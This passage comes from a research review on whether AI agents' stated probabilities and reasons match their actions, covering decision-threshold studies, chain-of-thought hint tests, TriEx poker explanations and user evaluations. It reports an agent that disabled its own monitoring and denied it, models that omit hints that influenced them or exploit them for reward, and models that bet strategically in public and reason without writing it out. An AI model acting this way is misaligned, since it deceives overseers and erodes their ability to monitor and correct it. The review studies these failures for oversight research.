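where x is the known evidence and each zⱼ is a possible value of something unknown, such as blood pressure. If a model gives a patient a 50% chance of high blood pressure, and a 50% chance of illness with it and 20% without, it should put the overall chance of illness at 35%. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models often break the rules of probability in ways similar to people. The models in the medical study were usually much less consistent than a conventional statistical predictor, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. An agent can act on a belief that does not fit with its other beliefs.

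Yamin and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about the agent's preferences, such data can test only independence and the shift in choices. An agent that passes both tests behaves like some near-rational agent that holds the stated beliefs, but its reports may still be distorted. For example, an agent that always halved its probabilities before reporting them would pass, because each report would still correspond to exactly one belief and higher reports would still go with higher beliefs. To detect this, the tester has to know at what probability the agent should act.

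### Inferring a decision threshold from choices

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, told models when to act and then inferred when they actually did. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Nine models gave three probability judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions per case.

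Twelve of the decisions came with instructions, in three equivalent forms. A model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease, p, is at least 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins four points or loses one. The bet is worth taking if 4p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, which also gives p ≥ 0.2.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The stated probability sets its scale, because on average it equals z. For each decision they fit

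log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when the right-hand side is zero, so the inferred threshold is the probability whose log-odds are −α/β. If α = 2.2 and β = 2, the log-odds are −1.1 and the threshold is 0.25. A model told to act at 20% would then require slightly stronger evidence than it should. Comparing the inferred threshold with the instructed one would also reveal the agent that halves its reports, because it would seem to act at 10% when told to act at 20%.

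The researchers show the thresholds of three models. Those of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, were closest to the instructions, followed by those of Qwen3 32B and then the small Gemma 3 4B. The wording also affected the weaker models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this gap between bets and rules.

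A belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best of them, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together. The stated probability was a much poorer substitute for those answers in weak models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

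When Smolin and Wilder repeated the independence test using the inferred belief instead of the stated one, little of the link between decisions and outcomes remained for capable models. This fits the idea that noise in the stated numbers caused some of the earlier failures. But they inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested, which may have hidden part of the link.

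Beliefs also depended on the model's reasoning in each conversation. In another experiment, two models wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case and stated a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Asking in a new conversation may therefore elicit a different belief from the one behind the action. To explain the kettle run, the developer should ask the question in a copy of that run that keeps the agent's earlier text.

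### How decisions and stated probabilities come apart

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a follow-up study on the same four medical tasks, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the models' stated probabilities and choices to infer the penalties they seemed to assign to missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferral. They also asked the models what penalties they used. The table gives the share of decisions that match the best choice under each set of penalties.

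| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred after adding its stated probability to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, the models' own accounts of their priorities predicted their choices poorly. When the researchers told the models to use particular costs, their choices usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much.

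The last column bears more directly on beliefs. The researchers took the probability a model had given in one conversation and added it to the decision prompt in another. The models then made firmer decisions and deferred less. If they had already been acting on that probability, adding it to the prompt should have changed little. Adding it might also have changed how they approached the task, for example by suggesting that a probability is enough for a diagnosis.

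Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the cost of a wrong belief from the cost of not acting on the stated one. If L(a) is the average loss from action a given the true probability, then

L(chosen) − L(best) = [L(implied) − L(best)] + [L(chosen) − L(implied)]

where "implied" is the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. The first bracket is the loss due to the stated belief, and the second is the loss due to departing from it.

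Suppose the true probability of illness is 0.3, and the loss is 8 for a missed case and 2 for a false alarm. The expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 if the patient is treated and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 if not. A model that states a probability of 0.15 should not treat, based on that estimate. If it treats anyway, the first bracket is +1 and the second is −1. A negative second bracket can mean that the model acted on a better belief than the one it reported. Sun and colleagues found a slightly negative average for the second bracket, −0.010 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on their hardest set of problems.

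A mismatch between a stated belief and an action can also be an ordinary mistake. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability outright and switched off its reasoning, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time. With moderate reasoning, it did so reliably.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to improve either its stated probabilities or its decisions. The results below are for a task where the model decides whether to issue hail warnings, with its beliefs and decisions elicited in separate conversations.

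| What the training rewarded | Change in loss due to stated beliefs | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 |

Training the model on decisions hardly improved its stated probabilities, and making those probabilities more accurate did little for its decisions. If both came from the same belief, improving one should have improved the other. Results were similar on a clinical task, but the contrast was weaker on artificial data. When the model stated its probability before deciding about hail, and could see that probability as it decided, training on probabilities reduced the total loss by 0.111. This small model used the probability in its decisions mainly when it was already in the text.

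### Forecasts and behaviour in the Trust Game

Some agents role-play a person and may state beliefs about what that person will do. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents with the Trust Game. In this game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount triples before it reaches the partner, who then decides how much to return. The agents played the sender and ran on Gemma 2 27B and two Llama 3.1 models.

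The researchers asked each model how traits such as age or openness affect trust or the amount sent. They then had the model play 50 characters and compared its stated ranking of groups with the amounts the characters sent. In the table, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Where the paper reports several traits separately, the table gives their median.

| Condition | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
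|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about trust, without mention of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Asked about trust, with the rules of the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Asked for dollar amounts, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Model's own beliefs added to the role-play prompt | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered beliefs imposed | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered beliefs imposed | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

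Telling the models about the game did not make their beliefs predict their behaviour more accurately. When asked for dollar amounts, the models also exaggerated how much traits matter. Reminding the models of their own beliefs, which the researchers call self-conditioning, strengthened the relation between beliefs and behaviour in both Llama models but removed it in Gemma. Imposed beliefs had little effect on behaviour, which is a problem for researchers who want to simulate a population with particular traits.

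These correlations are crude. Some traits have only two groups, such as US citizens and non-citizens, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1. With 50 characters and a few groups per trait, a small change in the amounts sent can reorder a ranking.

In a separate test, the agent predicted how much it would send in each of several rounds against a partner who returned a fixed amount ($1, $3 or $5) whenever able. Its error usually grew as it predicted further ahead, up to six rounds. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception against the $3 and $5 partners.

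The models were forecasting behaviour, not stating beliefs about a hidden fact, so the study shows more about how well these older models predict their own role-play than about whether they act on their beliefs. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that reason at greater length might be more consistent, but they did not test any.

### What a stated probability represents

These results support two readings. The model may have degrees of belief that influence many of its answers, and its stated probability may be a rough measurement of them. Or the stated probability may be a separate output that the model produces because someone asked for a number, and it need not affect the model's decisions.

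Smolin and Wilder's results are the best evidence for rough measurement. If stated beliefs were a separate output, it would be unclear why they predicted 13 decisions in three unrelated domains, or why they did so better in more capable models. The small error reductions for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in the medical tests also support rough measurement. Zhu and Griffiths also found that repeated judgements of the same event varied most when the average judgement was in the middle of the scale. They suggest that models, like people, may form each judgement from a small mental sample, which would make the stated number a noisy measure of something more stable.

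The training experiments are the clearest evidence that stated beliefs are a separate output, since they improved decisions while leaving the stated beliefs almost as poor as before. What a model states can also depend on who will see it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models bet on their own success in debates. When the bets were public, they disagreed with the numerical estimates in the models' private reasoning in 20.4% of cases, mostly because the bets were too high, compared with 9.4% to 17.6% in the other three set-ups. Some models wrote that they were betting strategically.

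When strong recent models answer one-off questions, their stated beliefs seem better described as a rough measurement of what guides their actions than as a separate output. For small models and those trained only on the quality of their decisions, a separate output remains a serious possibility. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, but that models retrained on narrow sets of examples often did. If a company retrains a model for its own support desk, tests of the original may no longer apply.

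A model that passed every test might still be misreporting its beliefs, since Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive the tester. The results also apply only to the kinds of cases tested. None of the decision tests followed an agent through a long run with tools, where its own earlier text can shape what it believes.

Consistency also doesn't make a belief correct or explain where it came from. If the kettle agent always believed that the last order in the list was the damaged one and always refunded it, its stated belief would fit its actions perfectly, but it might give a different reason for the refund if asked.

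## Comparing an agent's stated reasons with its actions

If the support manager asks the kettle agent why it refunded £65, the reply can't have caused the refund, since the agent wrote it afterwards. The sentence about the latest order at step 2 could have caused it, because the model read that sentence before acting. But the model may have settled on the last order in the list before writing the sentence, in which case the sentence only made the choice look reasonable.

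People may also give coherent accounts of their own behaviour that have little to do with its causes. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported this in 1977, in work cited by Wang and colleagues, who built TriEx.

To find out what a stated reason leaves out, researchers change something and see whether the action changes too.

### The hint test

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether two reasoning models mentioned hints that changed their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit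 hints for reward admitted it less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, several of them from late 2025 and early 2026, using 498 questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. The hint counts as influential if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. For these cases only, a judge decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

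The result is

disclosure rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Five kinds of verbal hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The last column of the table comes from a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unmatched cases to three other models.

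| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrase search first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags beside the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
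| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models disclosed rule-breaking hints more often than they disclosed social pressure, according to the main judge. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Readers may therefore hear about suspicious influences and miss ordinary ones, such as the order of a list.

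The two methods disagree because the phrase search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on it. A response that mentions the professor's opinion but presents the same answer as independently reached would pass the search and probably fail with the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method (98.9%) and seventh by the other (68.3%).

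The difference between Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier 39% isn't evidence of progress either, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model.

Some answers may also have changed by chance. When Young only moved the target option to first place, 3% of answers switched to it. With the hint about an earlier conversation, switches occurred in 11% of runs. If about 3% would have switched without the hint, then in more than a quarter of those 650 cases the model had no influence to disclose.

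A model's size did not predict its disclosure rate. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think each have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. The difference between reasoning texts and final answers was larger. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a line or two, with no reasons given. Either way, someone who sees only the reply learns least about what influenced it. A developer who gets another model's summary of the reasoning will see the acknowledgement only if that model includes it.

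### Does an omission make reasoning unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can omit one influence and still be accurate about others. The kettle agent may really have assumed that the customer meant the latest order, and done so because it came last. Its sentence at step 2 would then be true but incomplete. The paper also warns that keyword checks can mislead in the other direction, since a model can mention a hint that didn't affect its reasoning. Its experiments used the professor hint on three small models.

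An overseer may need less information than a developer, who needs to know the missing cause. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, argue that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring if it correlates with dangerous behaviour, even when it doesn't reflect the underlying computation.

The hint test also finds only omissions, so it can't show that a reason the model gave caused its answer. To test that, researchers have to change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. A result on exam questions therefore doesn't show whether a support-desk agent acts on the reasoning it writes.

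### One poker decision in TriEx

TriEx collects stated reasons over many decisions in a game. Wang and colleagues had six language models from 2025 play Texas Hold'em against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles, such as one that often calls (matches the bet) and rarely raises. In this game, each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear in three stages (three, one and one), and players bet before the first stage and after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call or raise.

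The decision below is invented, but it follows the format of the TriEx records.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | The agent has a pair of nines after three shared cards; there are 300 chips in the pot, and calling costs 100 |
| Opponent profile | Player 3: aggressiveness 0.8, bluff frequency 0.7 |
| Stated reason | "My pair is good enough against someone who bluffs this often." Hand: medium. Attitude: conservative. Goal: take a small edge. Profile used: player 3 |
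| Action | Call |
| Reference figures | Chance of winning 0.40; pot odds 0.25 |

If w is the chance of winning, and we ignore later betting, calling gains on average

w × 300 − (1 − w) × 100

chips. This is zero at w = 100/400 = 0.25, the pot odds. At 0.40 the call gains 60 chips, so it is a sound decision.

The agent writes its reason and then its decision in a single output. Wang and colleagues regard this as a safeguard against after-the-fact justification. The agent hasn't seen the result when it writes its reason, but the form also includes the intended action, so the model may settle on an action and fill in the rest to match.

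After each hand, the model updates an opponent's profile by reading statistics on their play and scoring five traits from 0 to 1: risk tolerance, aggressiveness, bluffing, readiness to call, and how often the opponent stays in until the players show their cards. The software moves each score by at most 0.05 per hand, so a score takes at least six hands to go from 0.5 to 0.8.

The models soon ranked the five fixed programs consistently by aggressiveness but disagreed more about risk tolerance. Some of that stability is inevitable because each update is limited. Wang and colleagues also compared the profiles with actual play, but high correlations were easier to obtain because they ranked only five programs and reported whichever statistic matched best for each trait.

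Finally, a judge and a rule checker audit the decision. The judge is one of the same six models in a different role. It sees the whole record, scores the reason from 1 to 5 on several measures, and flags any reason that looks like a rationalisation, meaning a justification made up to fit the action. Some scores follow fixed instructions, so if an agent that calls itself conservative raises by at least three-quarters of the pot, the judge must give it no more than 2 for consistency about risk. The rule checker is an ordinary program that penalises contradictions and missing statements. The call with the pair of nines would probably pass both checks.

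### Reasons before and after the shared cards

Wang and colleagues found that most reasons looked faithful before the shared cards appeared. Afterwards, the judge flagged most of them as rationalisations.

| Stage | Decisions | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by the rule checker | Judge's mean score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% | 3.92 |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% | 3.03 |
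| Four | 291 | 64% | 33% | 2.88 |
| Five | 192 | 65% | 39% | 2.86 |

Models differed too. Over all stages, the judge flagged 29% of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasons and 55% of GPT-4.1-mini's.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stated reasons become less faithful as decisions become more complex. They may be right, but the results have other possible explanations. Many early decisions are probably folds with poor cards, and a reason like "weak hand, minimise loss, fold" is unlikely to contradict the action. The judges also agreed less with the rule checker once shared cards were on the table, so some of the rise in flags could be due to worse judging.

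A larger problem is that neither auditor observes what caused an action. Suppose the agent with the pair of nines calls with every pair, whatever player 3's profile contains. Its remark about bluffing is then false, but both auditors would approve because the call makes sense and nothing in the record contradicts the remark. Now suppose the agent raises because it mistakes a weak hand for a strong one. Its explanation is faithful, but the judge must mark it down because the computed hand strength is "weak". Such a mistake seems possible in TriEx because the prompt that Wang and colleagues print has no field for the computed chance of winning, although they state that agents receive it.

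Another weakness of the rule checker is that it flagged all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 11% of the other 2,149. A large raise isn't evidence that the player invented the reason for it, yet high-risk actions make up more than half of the checker's flags. They also rose from 9% of decisions before the shared cards were dealt to 17% after the fifth, which accounts for about a third of the rise in flags. Wang and colleagues describe the checker as a reference point, not a measure of whether an explanation is correct. The checker mostly tests whether a decision and its description fit the mechanics of poker.

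### Changing one trait in a profile

TriEx does include an experiment that changes a possible cause. Wang and colleagues returned to recorded decisions, altered one trait in the opponent profiles, and had the model decide again. The new value of a trait p was

p′ = σ(logit(p) + δ)

Here logit converts p into log-odds, σ converts the result back, and δ had a magnitude of 2.5. An upward change raises a trait from 0.5 to 0.92, a shift that would take at least nine hands of normal play. Each condition had 50 runs.

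Altering aggressiveness changed 26% of actions, and altering risk tolerance changed 27%. Wang and colleagues report "directional consistency" of 89% and 88%, and conclude that agents' models of their opponents affect their decisions.

However, when the researchers reran the aggressiveness decisions with unchanged profiles as a control, 24.6% of actions still changed on average across the models, compared with 25.3% when they altered the trait. Almost all the changes seen after altering the trait therefore seem to be ordinary variation between runs.

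The direction of the changes also gives little evidence that the models were responding to how aggressive their opponents seemed. Qwen3 32B raised 4.2 percentage points more often when its opponents seemed more aggressive, and 3.8 points more often when they seemed less aggressive. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about 5 points less often in both cases. If perceived aggression were driving these changes, they should go in opposite directions.

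Wang and colleagues don't specify what the 88% and 89% are shares of. They can't be shares of the changed actions, because the net shifts between folding, calling and raising are far too small. The measure may count unchanged actions as consistent. If so, with 26% of actions changing, it would be 87% even if half of the changes went the wrong way. The differences between models fit this reading, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the fewest actions and has the highest consistency, while Llama 4 Maverick changed the most and has the lowest.

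Because the profile is part of the prompt, even a clear effect would show only that the agent responds to text it reads, such as "aggressiveness 0.92". It wouldn't show that the model holds a belief about player 3 that would persist without the text, or that it would have formed one unaided. The experiment changed only the numbers, so a sentence describing an opponent as cautious could have remained next to a high aggressiveness score, which might have weakened the effect.

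The same method could test the stated reasons directly. The agent has to name any profile that influenced it, so researchers could alter a named profile in some decisions and an unnamed one in others. If the reasons are faithful, altering a named profile should change more actions than altering an unnamed one or rerunning the decision with no alteration.

### How far to trust a model judge

Wang and colleagues also tested the judges. For stated reasons, they measured the rank correlation between each judge's scores and a rule-based reference. For opponent profiles, they measured the rank correlation between the judge's alignment score and the actual size of the error, and checked whether the judge could tell if the agent had ranked an opponent too high or too low on a trait.

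| Judge | Stated reasons: correlation with rules | Profiles: correlation with size of error | Profiles: direction of error correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 0.72 | 99.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.68 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.29 | 0.63 | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 97.3% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.27 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.38 | 0.12 | 95.6% |

They conclude that model judges are reliable for categories and rankings but not for absolute scores. Different judges ranked reasons similarly but used the 1–5 scale differently, so comparing two agents with one judge is safer than comparing scores from two judges.

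The near-perfect figures for direction are less impressive than they look, because the judge received both the agent's trait scores and the statistics they should match. It only had to compare two rankings, which a few lines of code could do. A judge can't check a stated reason this way, because nobody can give it the true cause.

The correlations for stated reasons are modest, at 0.37 to 0.46 for weak hands, and fall to 0.06 to 0.22 for strong hands, where the decision is harder. The appendix also reports a much higher correlation of 0.78 between model judging and the rules. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to combining several judges. But they also reprint the six figures in the first column as results for a stricter set of rules, so the difference may come from the rules instead.

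The judges all had the same text and the same instructions about when to give a low score, which could also explain their agreement.

### A false report about an action

Some false statements are easier to catch because they concern what an agent did rather than why. In October 2026, OpenAI described a GPT-6 Astra agent that was moving a program to new code. The agent removed the program's connection to a monitoring system to match the code it was copying, then told the programmer it had not. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent had also considered whether to keep the safeguard and took a routine coding instruction as permission to remove it. Anyone could expose the denial by comparing the code before and after, without knowing the agent's reasons.

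The reasons are harder to establish. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation so far and is still trying to work out whether its agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

### Reading internal activity as text

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into methods that inspect models' internal activity directly.

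One such method converts activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, V, learns to describe an activation h in words. The other, R, learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

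h → V(h) = description → R(description) = ĥ

Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation ĥ is close to the original activation h. An activation is hard to rebuild from a description that omits too much, so training should make the descriptions more informative, and the researchers' tests indicate that it does.

The method has produced evidence of thoughts that models don't write down. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions contained signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although its written reasoning never mentioned a test. In another experiment, investigators tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They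 succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, and in less than 3% without them.

The descriptions can also be wrong. According to one description, the model had read the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. Invented thoughts are much harder to detect than invented quotations, which a reader can check against the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still include false details. Even an accurate description shows only what information the model had at that point, and the model may not have acted on it.

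Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods. Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of computation, because each activation requires hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words). Such tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In the kettle run, if a description at step 2 mentioned the last item in the list, the developer would have a good hypothesis to test.

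## Measuring perceived and actual understanding

Suppose the developer reverses some order lists, confirms that the agent picks whichever order comes last, and tells the support manager. The manager finds the explanation clear and rates it five out of five. The next day a customer complains about the first of three parcels, the agent refunds the third, and the manager approves the refund. The explanation was faithful, but it did not help the manager catch the next mistake. A study that collected only ratings would count the explanation as a success, even though it would fail in a study that asked people to check refunds.

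### Ratings

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used only ratings. Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home. They read five explanations of the purchase and rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each was. They strongly preferred explanations that mentioned a value, such as getting home quickly.

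Designers can learn from the survey what kinds of explanation people will accept. "Believable" meant that the participant could imagine a human giving that answer, which is close to plausibility. The survey can't show whether participants understood SAM, because they weren't asked what SAM would do if, say, a bicycle were available.

Trust ratings also partly reflect the person who gives them. Among 74 participants, trust in SAM correlated at 0.46 with general trust in technology, which the survey measured before introducing SAM. A trust score for one explanation therefore means little unless the same people, or a randomly chosen group, also rate an alternative.

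### Tasks with right answers

The table applies the common measures to the kettle agent.

| Measure | Example | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of understanding or satisfaction | "I understand why the agent refunded £65" | The reader feels informed | Whether the reader has the right idea |
| Rating of helpfulness | "This explanation helped me" | The reader would like to keep the explanation | Whether the reader does anything better with it |
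| Rating of trust | "I trust this refund" | The reader may be willing to rely on the agent | Whether the agent deserves it |
| Confidence in an answer | "How sure are you?" | Confidence is well placed, if sure answers are right more often | How the reader reached the answer |
| Finding an error | "Which step went wrong?" | The reader can check this run | Whether the reader would look for errors without a prompt |
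| Predicting the next action | "Which item will the agent refund for this new customer?" | The reader has learned a pattern in the agent's behaviour | Whether the pattern is the agent's actual rule |
| Accepting or rejecting outputs | "Is this refund right?" | The reader can tell right outputs from wrong ones | Whether that ability comes from the explanation |
| Answering a "what if" question | "What if the list had been in reverse order?" | The reader knows something the action depends on | Causes that the question does not cover |

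To grade an answer to a "what if" question, researchers must know what the agent would have done. They have to rerun the agent or use one whose rule they already know.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and answers from the same 100 people. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of one moment of play and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

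| Explanation | Goal identified correctly | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of the parts of the screen that influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. When they felt "very confident" with it, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but their answers with it were the second most accurate. That result overstates how much the forecast helped them understand the agent. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign without understanding the agent. Their accuracy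 on the other three goals was close to chance.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such clues harder to find. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

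Participants predicted 69% of classes correctly with fully correct highlighting and 52.5% at 55% overlap, where chance was 50%. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked fell from 59% to 37%, so more than a third still reported understanding it when their group predicted barely better than chance. Participants also rated the explanations on four other statements, but these added little. Averaged across the groups, the five ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83 and with prediction accuracy at no more than 0.24.

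Good predictions did not prove understanding either. Of the 51 people with fully correct highlighting, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 described the AI's rule correctly afterwards. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

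Some studies include "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information, such as "The agent refunded this order because this was the order to refund." In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people reported being satisfied with placebic explanations, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with test results. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that actionable explanations improved people's performance, but their survey answers showed no significant difference between actionable explanations, placebic explanations and no explanation. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison with a similar result, in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

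Testing whether people understand long traces requires different questions. In *ReTrace* (2025), which tests ways of displaying a model's reasoning, participants summarised the model's main strategy, named the step at which it became confident in its answer, and pointed out unnecessary steps. A Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal is already known, but somebody has to judge when a model became confident, so the answer key needs the same checks as any other coding of a trace.

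### Formulas for acceptance and discrimination

When a user accepts or rejects an agent's outputs, every judgement falls into one of four cells.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | a | b |
| Output is wrong | c | d |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

accuracy = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

acceptance of right outputs = a / (a + b)

acceptance of wrong outputs = c / (c + d)

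discrimination = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

false trust = c / (a + c)

Acceptance of wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, measures overreliance. False trust is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Its formula comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which used it to compare several kinds of explanation. Discrimination is 1 for a user who accepts every right output and no wrong ones, and 0 for a user who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

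Suppose that one manager judges 20 refunds, 10 right and 10 wrong, without an explanation, and a similar manager judges the same 20 with one. These numbers are invented:

| | Right refunds accepted | Wrong refunds accepted | Accuracy | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 70% | 0.4 | 2/8 = 25% |
| With explanation | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 0.4 | 4/12 = 33% |

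The explanation makes the manager accept two more right refunds and two more wrong ones. It would look useful in a study that reported only the rise in right refunds accepted, from 6 to 8, and harmful in one that reported only the rise in wrong ones, from 2 to 4. Signal detection theory, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies to explanations, separates sensitivity (how well a person tells two things apart) from bias (how readily the person says yes). In this example, the explanation changes the manager's bias but not their sensitivity.

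Accuracy can hide this when most outputs are right. If the two managers kept the same acceptance rates but 90% of refunds were right, accuracy would rise from 62% without the explanation to 78% with it, although discrimination would still be 0.4. A manager who approved everything would be 90% accurate. Palod and colleagues therefore made half of the answers in their study wrong. They point out that when an AI is almost always right, false trust is rare whatever users do, so every explanation seems to work.

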